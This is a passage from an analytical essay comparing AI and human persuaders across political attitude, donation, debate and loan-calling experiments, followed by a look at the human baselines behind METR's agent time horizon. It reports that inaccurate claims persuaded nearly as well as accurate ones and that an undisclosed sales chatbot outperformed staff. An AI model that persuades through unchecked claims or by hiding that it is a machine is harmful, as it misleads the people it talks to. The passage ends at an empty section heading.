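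The AI also had help, because the researchers in these three experiments told every model to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. AI's lead over them was 6.0 percentage points (pp), and its advantage did not depend on which approach the humans reported.

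### How far the lead shrinks

The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's margin over it, from the November 2026 revision of the paper. The last two columns are calculated from these figures. The ratio is AI's effect (the human effect plus the margin) divided by the human effect, and the baseline share uses random laypeople as the starting point.

| Human group | Human effect (pp) | AI's margin (pp) | Ratio | Baseline share |
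|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 | – |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 32% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Coached elite debaters (second experiment) | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 50% |
| Professional canvassers (third experiment) | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 28% |

For elite debaters, the sum is:

baseline share = (8.2 − 4.6) ÷ 8.2 = 0.44

Replacing survey workers with champion debaters therefore removes a little under half of AI's lead. AI's persuasive effect is 2.7 times that of the survey workers and 1.6 times that of the debaters.

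The debaters' results also show that skilled people persuade better than laypeople, which the mismatch argument requires. The debaters shifted attitudes by 3.6 pp more than the laypeople, an effect about 77% larger. That difference includes the effect of the debaters' extra preparation and pay.

The 44% figure is a rough estimate. If the debaters' true advantage over laypeople were one point smaller or larger, with AI's effect unchanged, the share would be 32% or 56%. The share also depends on which AI conversations are included. The main analysis pools AI's results from all three experiments, which gives an effect of about 12.9 pp, while the average in the first two experiments was 13.9 pp. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, AI's margin over them was 6.0 pp instead of 4.6. If the debaters' lead over laypeople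 stays at 3.6 pp, the share becomes 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 6.0), or about 38%.

The second calculation is fairer to the AI because it compares people and models from the same experiment. A range of roughly 38% to 44% is therefore a better summary than either number alone.

The same adjustment makes the coaching look more useful. In the main table, AI's margin is only half a point smaller against coached debaters, at 4.1 pp instead of 4.6 pp. Measured within each experiment, the margin is 4.1 pp with coaching and 6.0 pp without it, and the baseline share for coached debaters becomes about 55%. The coached group took part in a later experiment, after completing the first one, and 13 of the original debaters were no longer in it. The improvement could therefore come from the tool, extra practice or the change in the group's membership. The AI was still more persuasive than the coached debaters, although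 they tied with an AI that the researchers had slowed down and limited to human-length messages.

The canvassers had the highest hourly pay and the most experience of persuading strangers, but they did worse than the debaters and no better than the selected laypeople. Their effect was 6.9 pp (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), so the difference from the selected laypeople's 7.2 pp could easily be chance. A canvasser's skill may lie partly in voice, posture and knowing when to stop talking, which don't help in a text conversation. Ten thousand conversations for charities and other causes may also be poor practice for arguing about a policy that somebody else has picked, whereas competitive debaters routinely build a case for an assigned side.

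The estimated effect of expertise therefore depends on which experts are tested. Professional experience removed about 28% of AI's margin when the experts were canvassers, and up to 44% when they were debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than any group they tested, and that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A message from a friend or a family doctor might work better than any message from a stranger.

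Fatigue and repeated participation don't explain AI's lead. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results didn't decline as they went on. AI also led in persuadees' first sessions, before repeated participation could affect them, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

### Asking for money

People can move a marker on an attitude scale from 50 to 60 without giving anything up. In the fourth experiment, persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their conversation partner was Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The control group again had a non-political chat with an AI.

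People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval, 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher.

AI's effect on donations was a little over three times that of the canvassers, while its effect on attitudes was less than twice theirs. The ratio for donations is imprecise because the canvassers' effect was small and uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is therefore the safer figure to remember.

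No laypeople took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much survey workers would have raised and yields no baseline share. The researchers also chose the two sides differently. For the AI side, they used a single model, the one that had performed most consistently in the earlier experiments, and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had already worked in research on political action. The human score was an average over 18 people.

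The canvassers were familiar with the cause, but the medium and the sum were unusual for them. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each on average, while participants in the experiment could give at most £1, which the researchers had provided. Asking someone for a few pence of unexpected money may take different skills from asking for a real gift. Hackenburg and colleagues describe donating in the experiment as consequential but low-stakes.

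### Political consultants and GPT-4

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), eight political consultants from US firms wrote persuasive messages of under 200 words for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good answer to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote to the same brief, with a target of 187 words to match the consultants' average. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans read messages from either the consultants or GPT-4, or read none, and rated their support for each claim.

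Some versions of GPT-4 posed as a Democrat or a Republican, which made little difference overall. The table shows results for the version that did not pose as anyone. A positive number means GPT-4's messages shifted opinion further than the consultants' did.

| What the messages argued | GPT-4's lead (points on a 100-point scale) | Probably more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | No |
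| Deportation is not a good solution | −0.1 | No |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | No |
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | Yes |
| Deportation is a good solution | 3.4 | Borderline |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 | Yes |

The first three positions lean left in US politics and the last three lean right. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. GPT-4's average lead was 0.8 points, close to a tie, when the consultants argued for the left-leaning positions, and 4.6 points when they argued for the right-leaning ones.

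One explanation is that the consultants didn't try as hard on messages they disliked. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which is some evidence against this, though a person can write 187 words without trying hard. They may also have been less skilled at writing them, since a consultant who has spent years persuading people to accept vaccine mandates may not know which arguments work on the other side. The lay debaters who faced GPT-4 in the study by Salvi and colleagues showed no such pattern, and GPT-4's lead over them was, if anything, larger when they believed what they were arguing.

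The near-tie on left-leaning messages is probably the best estimate of how GPT-4 compared with consultants doing their normal job, though the task only roughly matched that job. Consultants usually write slogans, speeches or debate answers, often in teams and over weeks, rather than single paragraphs on their own. The sample was also small, with three consultant messages per position, so one weak message could account for a third of a result.

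GPT-4, a 2023 model, could not write more than the consultants or adapt to a reader's replies. Under those conditions it roughly matched these professionals, who were arguing for their own side, whereas newer models in live chat have beaten every human group so far. Because the newer models also had a freer format, the two results can't show whether the model or the format mattered more.

### A hundred formal debates

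Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, tested Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. Each debate had six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which one side argues for a motion and the other argues against it. Five raters read an anonymised version of each debate, picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

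Llama roughly tied with the human debaters, winning 51.2% of the time, and came sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. The raters generally scored it above the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about level with them on most matters of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The win rate is fairly imprecise. With five verdicts on each of 100 debates, it presumably represents 256 wins out of 500. Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 56%, and verdicts on the same debate are surely not independent.

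This looks very different from the attitude experiments, in which debaters lost to AI by a clear margin. The model was weaker, and the scoring was based on raters who watched both sides and judged which performed better, whereas participants in the attitude experiments were themselves the targets of persuasion. Raters did tend to move towards the side they had declared the winner, but they did so whether the winner was Llama or a human, so the shift doesn't show which was better at changing minds.

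The debates don't yield a baseline share either, because no laypeople took part. They do show that five individual humans could outrank a capable language model on debate scores. Kobi Hackenburg worked on all three of these comparisons with experts, so they are not quite independent. Two field trials by unrelated teams, both using phone calls, had results in opposite directions.

### Selling loans and collecting debts

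In the first trial, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a company's chatbot or its human staff and counted purchases. The calls followed a tight structure and made an attractive offer to renew a loan. When the company didn't reveal that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

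This is the mismatch argument in its purest form. Give the inexperienced workers a score of 1, and the proficient workers and the chatbot both score 4:

baseline share = (4 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1

A company that had tested the bot only against new recruits would have reported that it was four times as good as a human, but it had no lead over proficient staff. This was in 2019, with a bot that could not have kept up an open-ended conversation.

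The chatbot also lost its lead when it said at the start that it was a machine. Purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which takes its score from 4 to about 0.8, slightly below the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot and script were the same.

In the second trial, reported in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese lender phoned customers who had missed a loan payment to persuade them to pay. Its AI caller sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time, and replied from a script in a voice that was easily recognisable as synthetic. For part of its caseload, the lender randomly assigned half the borrowers to human callers only and the other half to the AI for four days before humans took over.

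On the first day of calls, the AI collected 8.8 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans did, a shortfall of about a third. By the end of the AI's four days of calls, the gap had grown to 12 points. Most of it closed after humans took over, but a year later the borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 0.7 points less. They were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

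The humans called more often, which explains some, but not most, of the AI's shortfall. In the first call that each borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to obtain a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking it.

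The choice of human baseline hardly mattered here. Callers who had been with the company for four months or less collected only 1.1 points less on the first day than more experienced colleagues, so even the newer callers must have beaten the AI by about 8 points. The baseline share has no meaning in this case because the AI trailed every group of humans.

Experience made a fourfold difference in one set of phone calls and almost none in the other. The jobs and the workers differed, and a debt collector with a month's training may be more experienced than an "inexperienced" salesperson. Neither trial is much evidence about the models of 2026, which don't answer from a list of seven categories. But both show that how AI compares with people can depend on features missing from text experiments with anonymous partners, such as an obvious machine voice or a request that is painful to meet. The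 evidence is mixed on whether people resist persuasion they know comes from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

### Does persuasive skill vary enough to matter?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still doubt that better human opponents would change the results much. On this view, hardly anyone is good at changing strangers' minds, and even the most gifted are only slightly better than the rest. Recruiting champions would then barely raise the human baseline, and AI would lead the best human persuaders by almost as much as it leads laypeople.

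The strongest evidence for this comes from the attitude experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much the true effects of individual persuaders varied within each group. The standard deviation was typically only about 0.7 pp. The best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, compared with an average of 13.9 pp for AI in the same experiments. Even if the baseline had been the best human, as it was for each research task in *TasteVal*, AI would have been about 4 pp ahead.

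But the groups can differ a lot even if people within each group vary little. The debaters' average was 3.6 pp above the laypeople's, which is about five of these standard deviations. If laypeople vary as little as the estimate suggests, the best of the 132 would have a true effect of around 6.5 pp, which is still below the average debater's. So the sceptic is right that it makes little difference which layperson or which debater one picks, but wrong that the two groups are interchangeable.

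That pattern is odd if persuasion is mainly a talent, because talents usually vary within groups as well as between them. As a check, suppose the true ability of the selection tournament's 1,154 entrants followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, and the best 87 were identified perfectly. Those 87 would be about 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.3 pp, above average. The selected laypeople scored 2.5 pp more than the random ones, even though the many errors in a real tournament would make the expected gain smaller than 1.3 pp.

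Selection alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Much of the rest probably came from practice, bigger prizes and familiarity with the format. The coached debaters' results support this, since they were already champions and still improved by a further 1.4 pp. If this is right, a good part of the baseline share comes from how people prepared for the conversation, and less of it from who they were.

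The estimate of 0.7 pp is uncertain because each debater held only about 18 conversations and individual attitudes fluctuate for many reasons, which makes a persuader's true effect hard to measure. For the elite debaters, the statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, which can't literally be true, and the researchers substituted the average from the other groups. If persuaders' true effects vary more than this, selection could explain more of the tournament's effect.

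Relative to their average effect, professionally made messages vary more than the persuaders in live chat. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The average ad changed vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of election. The standard deviation between ads was roughly half the average, so an ad that works 50% better or worse than the typical one is quite common. Among the live-chat persuaders, the standard deviation was about 15% of the average layperson's effect and 8% of the average debater's.

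One possible reason is that a persuader's score averages over many conversations and several issues, so good and bad days cancel out, while an ad is a single fixed message. The result of comparing AI with an ad may therefore depend heavily on which ad the researchers choose. A campaign that knew which of its ads was best could raise the human baseline considerably by using it.

Political professionals don't seem to know which messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Both groups did barely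 better than chance, and the practitioners were no more accurate than the laypeople. Hewitt and colleagues likewise found that popular theories of what makes an ad persuasive, such as going negative or using testimonials, explained very little. Features associated with stronger ads in one election were not associated with them in the next.

This supports the sceptic when the human baseline is a set of fixed messages. If consultants can't tell a strong message from a weak one, hiring them to write a paragraph may not set a much higher baseline than hiring an ordinary good writer. The consultants' near-tie with GPT-4 on their own side's positions is consistent with this.

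The finding isn't universal. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, researchers asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to forecast how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear a mask. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated how well the messages would work. This weakens the general claim but doesn't overturn it, because the study covered only seven messages on one topic, compared with 172 on 21 issues.

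Laypeople's writing also differs in quality, or at least in how readers judge it. In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* (2023), Lees, Todd and Barranti paid nearly 600 people to write a political argument, with double pay for the top quarter, and had 3,131 others rate the results. Most of the writers' traits, such as intellectual humility, had very small effects on the ratings, under a tenth of a standard deviation. But the raters largely agreed on the ranking of the arguments, with a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

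The 0.83 describes averages over many judges, about 30 per argument, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that some people write far better arguments than others. If the figure refers to averages of that size, the agreement between any two individual judges was only about 0.14. Readers share some sense of what a good argument is, but detecting it requires averaging many ratings. The judges also rated how strong the arguments seemed, which can be a poor guide to how many minds the arguments change, as the dispute over OpenAI's persuasion tests showed.

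Most of the evidence that expertise matters little concerns people who write or choose a message and never hear back from the reader. Live conversation gives skilled persuaders more opportunity to use their skill, because they can find out the other person's objections and answer them. In the one setting where researchers have compared laypeople and trained debaters in live chat, the debaters' effect was more than 1.5 times that of the laypeople.

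## What happens when AI must write as briefly and slowly as people

The champion debaters who lost to AI also wrote much more slowly than it did. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to type an average reply of 54 words, or 34 words a minute. The AI models averaged 294 words in under a second. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs over a minute to read a reply that long, so the AI conversations moved at the reader's pace, while people talking to a debater had to wait for each reply to be written.

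Recruiting better debaters does little to close the gap in writing speed, since a world champion debater probably types about as fast as anyone else. In their second experiment, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI persuaders to human throughput, meaning the amount of text a person produces per unit of time.

### How the researchers slowed the AI down

The delay was simple to match. Software held back each of the AI's replies for a random time that averaged 92 seconds.

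Length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words obeyed only loosely. Some regularly overshot and others fell short. The researchers settled for matching the average over the whole experiment, and gave each model a new target every day:

new target = (51 − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

The share collected is the fraction of planned conversations already completed, and the average so far is the model's own average message length. Suppose a model has finished 40% of its conversations and averaged 60 words per message. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51.

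The table shows what each side did. A checkable claim is one that a fact-checker could verify. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect relative to unconstrained AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | – | about 3 | −6.0 |
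| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | 0 |

When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as people, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The data are consistent with a tie or a small lead for either side.

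The constrained AI still wrote more per conversation than the coached debaters, roughly 350 words compared with about 280, because its conversations lasted 6.4 turns and theirs lasted 4.7. If the totals had been equal, the debaters might have come out slightly ahead. The limits also matched only what the persuadee could see. A debater spent those 110 seconds reading, thinking and typing, while the AI composed its reply almost at once and then waited.

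Writing more and faster explains only part of AI's lead over ordinary people. The constrained AI shifted attitudes by about 9.7 pp, the same as the coached debaters and twice the survey workers' 4.7 pp. Unconstrained AI was about 9 pp ahead of the survey workers in these experiments. Limiting it to human length and speed removed about 4 points of that lead and left about 5. This breakdown combines results from two experiments, so it is approximate.

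### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because its speed lets it fit more checkable claims into a conversation. They call this the claim-density account, although it concerns the total number of claims, not the number per word. The constrained AI was less persuasive than the unconstrained AI even though its claims were denser, at about one every 29 words compared with about one every 52.

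The researchers counted claims with software that extracted them from every message and checked them by web search. They compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, which included the different groups of people and the AI models. A line relating persuasive effect to the logarithm of the claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between conditions (R² = 0.89).

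The R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the noise, so the number of claims may predict group averages very well but predict poorly whether a particular person will change their mind. The 13 conditions also differed in many ways besides the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same R² among the human groups alone, but the first two experiments had only four human groups. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 6% of the time.

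The constrained condition is stronger evidence in one respect. The researchers assigned it at random, so the limits on the AI caused its loss of 4.2 pp. But those limits cut the length of its replies by about four-fifths, added a minute and a half of waiting and removed two-thirds of its claims, all at the same time. Any of these changes could have caused the loss. An experiment to separate their effects would need an AI that writes long replies slowly, one that writes short replies instantly, and one that fills 294 words with stories or sympathy and hardly any facts.

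Two further analyses support claims over the alternatives. In a statistical model that included both words and claims, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. And when the researchers constrained the AI, persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. The ratings are weaker evidence, because people who weren't persuaded will probably think less of the arguments, whatever the reason they weren't persuaded.

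The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain the tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters. Constraining the AI cut its claims about threefold, from 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp. The constrained AI still made about 2.6 times as many claims as the debaters, who made 4.6. If the same proportional drop in claims always reduced persuasion by the same amount, the debaters should have trailed the constrained AI by about 3.6 pp, but they didn't trail it at all. Either each of their claims persuaded more, or part of the AI's loss came from the delay and the shorter messages. There is a similar hint in Hackenburg and colleagues' regression. With the constrained AI included, humans were about 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

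The claims also don't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion (R² = 0.75) less well than the total number of claims did. Persuadees seemed unable to spot false claims, since their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that works on a given person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or long, instant replies might leave them no time to think of objections. Opinions formed without time to object tend to fade faster, but in a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of humans'. The remaining human effect was indistinguishable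 from zero, so this shows only that AI's effect didn't fade noticeably faster.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether supplying information makes AI more persuasive. A commentary on a large study of voters, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found that the prominence of explicit sources, evidence and numbers was unrelated to attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association. In the same experiment, telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. These results don't directly contradict findings based on counts of claims, because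 the ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, but they make it less likely that adding more factual claims generally increases persuasion.

The explanation based on claims may also hold only for attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and others found that, across 15 conditions, AI's effect on support for a petition was uncorrelated with its effect on signing it. The donation experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so the canvassers could have done worse there for a different reason.

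### The rival explanation: AI sounds surer

Liu and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid survey workers in a quiz experiment, and proposed that Claude outperformed them partly because it expressed more conviction. They counted maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups is due to some other feature on which they differ. When the analysis also included word count, hedging and other features, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant share of Claude's lead.

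That isn't much evidence against length, however. In this analysis, maximizers accounted for an estimated 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 7.9, and word count for 4.8. The word-count estimate was much larger, but its wide interval (−1.4 to 10.9) included zero. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek v3 used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded less, and they warn that maximizers may be a proxy for something they didn't measure.

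Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own conversations and found no support for it. Their AI models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce AI's lead. The two results could both be right because the tasks differ. In a quiz, a confident tone may suggest that the other person knows the answer, but anyone can sound confident about a contested policy, so confidence there is weak evidence. A randomised experiment supports throughput as an explanation for AI's lead over skilled humans, but no such experiment supports conviction.

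Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* gives a third explanation for AI's advantage: the range of knowledge it can draw on. But the constrained AI had the same knowledge as the unconstrained one and only tied with the coached debaters, so knowledge seems to give AI a lead over such people only when the AI can convey a lot of it.

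### What the chat format took from the humans

The bans on pasting and on typing while waiting look more serious in this light, because both reduce how much text a debater can send. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and others, gives some idea of how much pasting could help. It compared AI conversations with a fixed 200-word message written by an AI. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% for GPT-4o (about 3 pp) and 52% for GPT-4.5 (about 3.6 pp). Those figures imply that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 pp, roughly what canvassers and selected laypeople achieved in a live conversation. The two studies had different participants, and a human's prepared text may be worse than an AI's. Still, a debater who could paste 200 good words and use the remaining time to answer objections might have done noticeably better.

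Letting people speak would help them even more. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 452 spoken conversations about feminism between survey participants and GPT-4o, which averaged 1,310 words in just over ten minutes. That is about 126 words a minute for the two sides together, nearly four times the debaters' typing speed. An AI can't use its full writing speed in a spoken conversation, because the listener hears only one word at a time. GPT-4o still moved opinions towards whichever side it had to defend, even though its instructions limited each reply to 125 tokens (somewhat under 100 words) and didn't ask it to persuade anyone.

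That experiment had no human persuaders, and neither did two others with AI voices. *The Sound of Persuasion* had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI voices, but it compared male-sounding voices with female-sounding ones. In the spoken condition of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), which had only 24 people, AI persuaded more than control dialogues did.

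OpenAI compared GPT-4o with human speakers in a test with more than 3,800 participants. According to its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in 2024, spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the persuasive effect of conversations with another human, and its recorded audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. GPT-4o may have done worse because it was a weak persuader, rather than because speech evened out the pace. It was also no more persuasive overall than professional writers in OpenAI's text tests, where its pace wasn't limited. OpenAI identifies the other speaker only as a human, so it is unclear what kind of speaker GPT-4o was compared with.

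A voice may convey warmth or authority, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in speech or face to face. But they cite recent research that found only a small benefit of video over text in political messages, and none from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video calls. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, a Hebrew-language study by Havin and Kleinman (2025), people adopted the views of AI and human partners to a similar extent in every conversation format.

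Neither pasting nor speech would give the human persuaders the trust that a friend already has, since they were strangers to their persuadees.

### Should speed count?

There is a good case for leaving speed out of the comparison. Typing at 34 words a minute has no bearing on whether AI makes better arguments than a champion debater. A campaign could also make up some of the difference in speed by letting its staff paste text, putting two people on each chat or using the phone instead. It seems odd to call AI the better persuader if its lead depends on denying human persuaders these ordinary tools.

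The first argument for counting speed is that people will encounter AI without these limits, since no campaign that pays for a chatbot will make it wait 92 seconds and stop at 55 words. The second is that AI does more than type quickly. In under a second, it takes in a stranger's objection, finds several relevant facts and arranges them into an answer, which prepared text can't do for an objection nobody foresaw. On this view, slowing the AI down removes part of the ability that the experiment was meant to measure.

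Both arguments concern speed within one conversation. AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which an average effect per conversation doesn't measure. The practical value of this capacity is uncertain, because somebody still has to get voters to talk to the chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports research that put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but found that traditional methods scaled up more effectively.

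Agents also work fast, which matters more for the persuasion-agency gap. METR's time horizon measures a task by how long it takes skilled people, and an agent may finish the same task in far less time. In *TasteVal*, experts and AI systems had equal time budgets, so a faster worker could try more things. None of the agent evaluations described so far made an agent wait as long as a person would take to read an error message and type the next command.

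A fair comparison therefore has to apply the same rule to persuasion and agency. If speed counts, AI keeps its lead of about 4 pp over coached debaters, and agents keep their current scores. If speed doesn't count, AI only ties with those debaters, and agents have to be slowed down too. That would lower their scores where time limits restrict how much they can attempt, but would change little where they have unlimited time. Comparing the constrained persuasion result with full-speed agent results would make the gap between the two fields look smaller than it is, because AI would have been slowed down only for persuasion.

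## The human testers behind METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a result such as "12 hours" depends on who the people were, what they already knew and which of their attempts METR counted. The time horizon doesn't account for how fast an agent works, although agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

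These choices matter because METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI agency. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost the chart so often that many call it "the METR graph", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the underlying benchmark the best one available for predicting when very capable AI will arrive.

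### How human hours become a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on three sets of tasks. The 66 shortest tasks, called SWAA, take between 1 and 30 seconds each. One example is picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are research-engineering problems with an eight-hour limit.

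The calculation has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and this average is the task's length.
2. An agent attempts the same task several times (about eight in the original paper), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
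4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The first step averages the times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product, where n is the number of people. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people usually take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the agents' success better.

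The curve has a simple formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is one half. Setting the chance to 80% instead gives:

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1 ÷ β)

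Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file to report a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6. The model's 50% horizon is about ten times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models in the 2025 paper.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when that length is its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

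The formula uses only the ratio t ÷ h, so if every task had taken the humans 25% longer, the agent's horizon would be 25% longer too, even if the agent had performed exactly the same.

### Who the humans were

METR's main baseliners are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

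The testers were usually new to the particular problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that its times probably overestimate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. Compared with the people in the persuasion experiments, they are closer to the professional canvassers than to the survey workers or the champion debaters. One of the paper's main authors writes in a later METR note that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster.

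The human testers also differ by task length. METR timed its employees on the SWAA tasks and dropped five of the original 71 because more than one employee failed them. Most of the HCAST times come from contractors. For RE-Bench, METR told contractors to score as high as they could in eight hours, so the length of those tasks is a time limit rather than a measured completion time. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These contractors could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

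METR estimated the length of the remaining 21 tasks, all in HCAST. These and the 148 tasks with human times add up to 169, although the paper elsewhere counts 170.

Kwa and colleagues report that people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks and 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the two longer sets. An appendix lists the same 286 successes out of only about 460 attempts, all on HCAST, which makes the rate 62%. The extra hundred or so attempts may come from RE-Bench, where people aimed for a high score instead of a pass mark, but Kwa and colleagues don't explain the difference. By either count, these well-qualified people failed in more than a third of their attempts at the longer tasks.

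### Which attempts count

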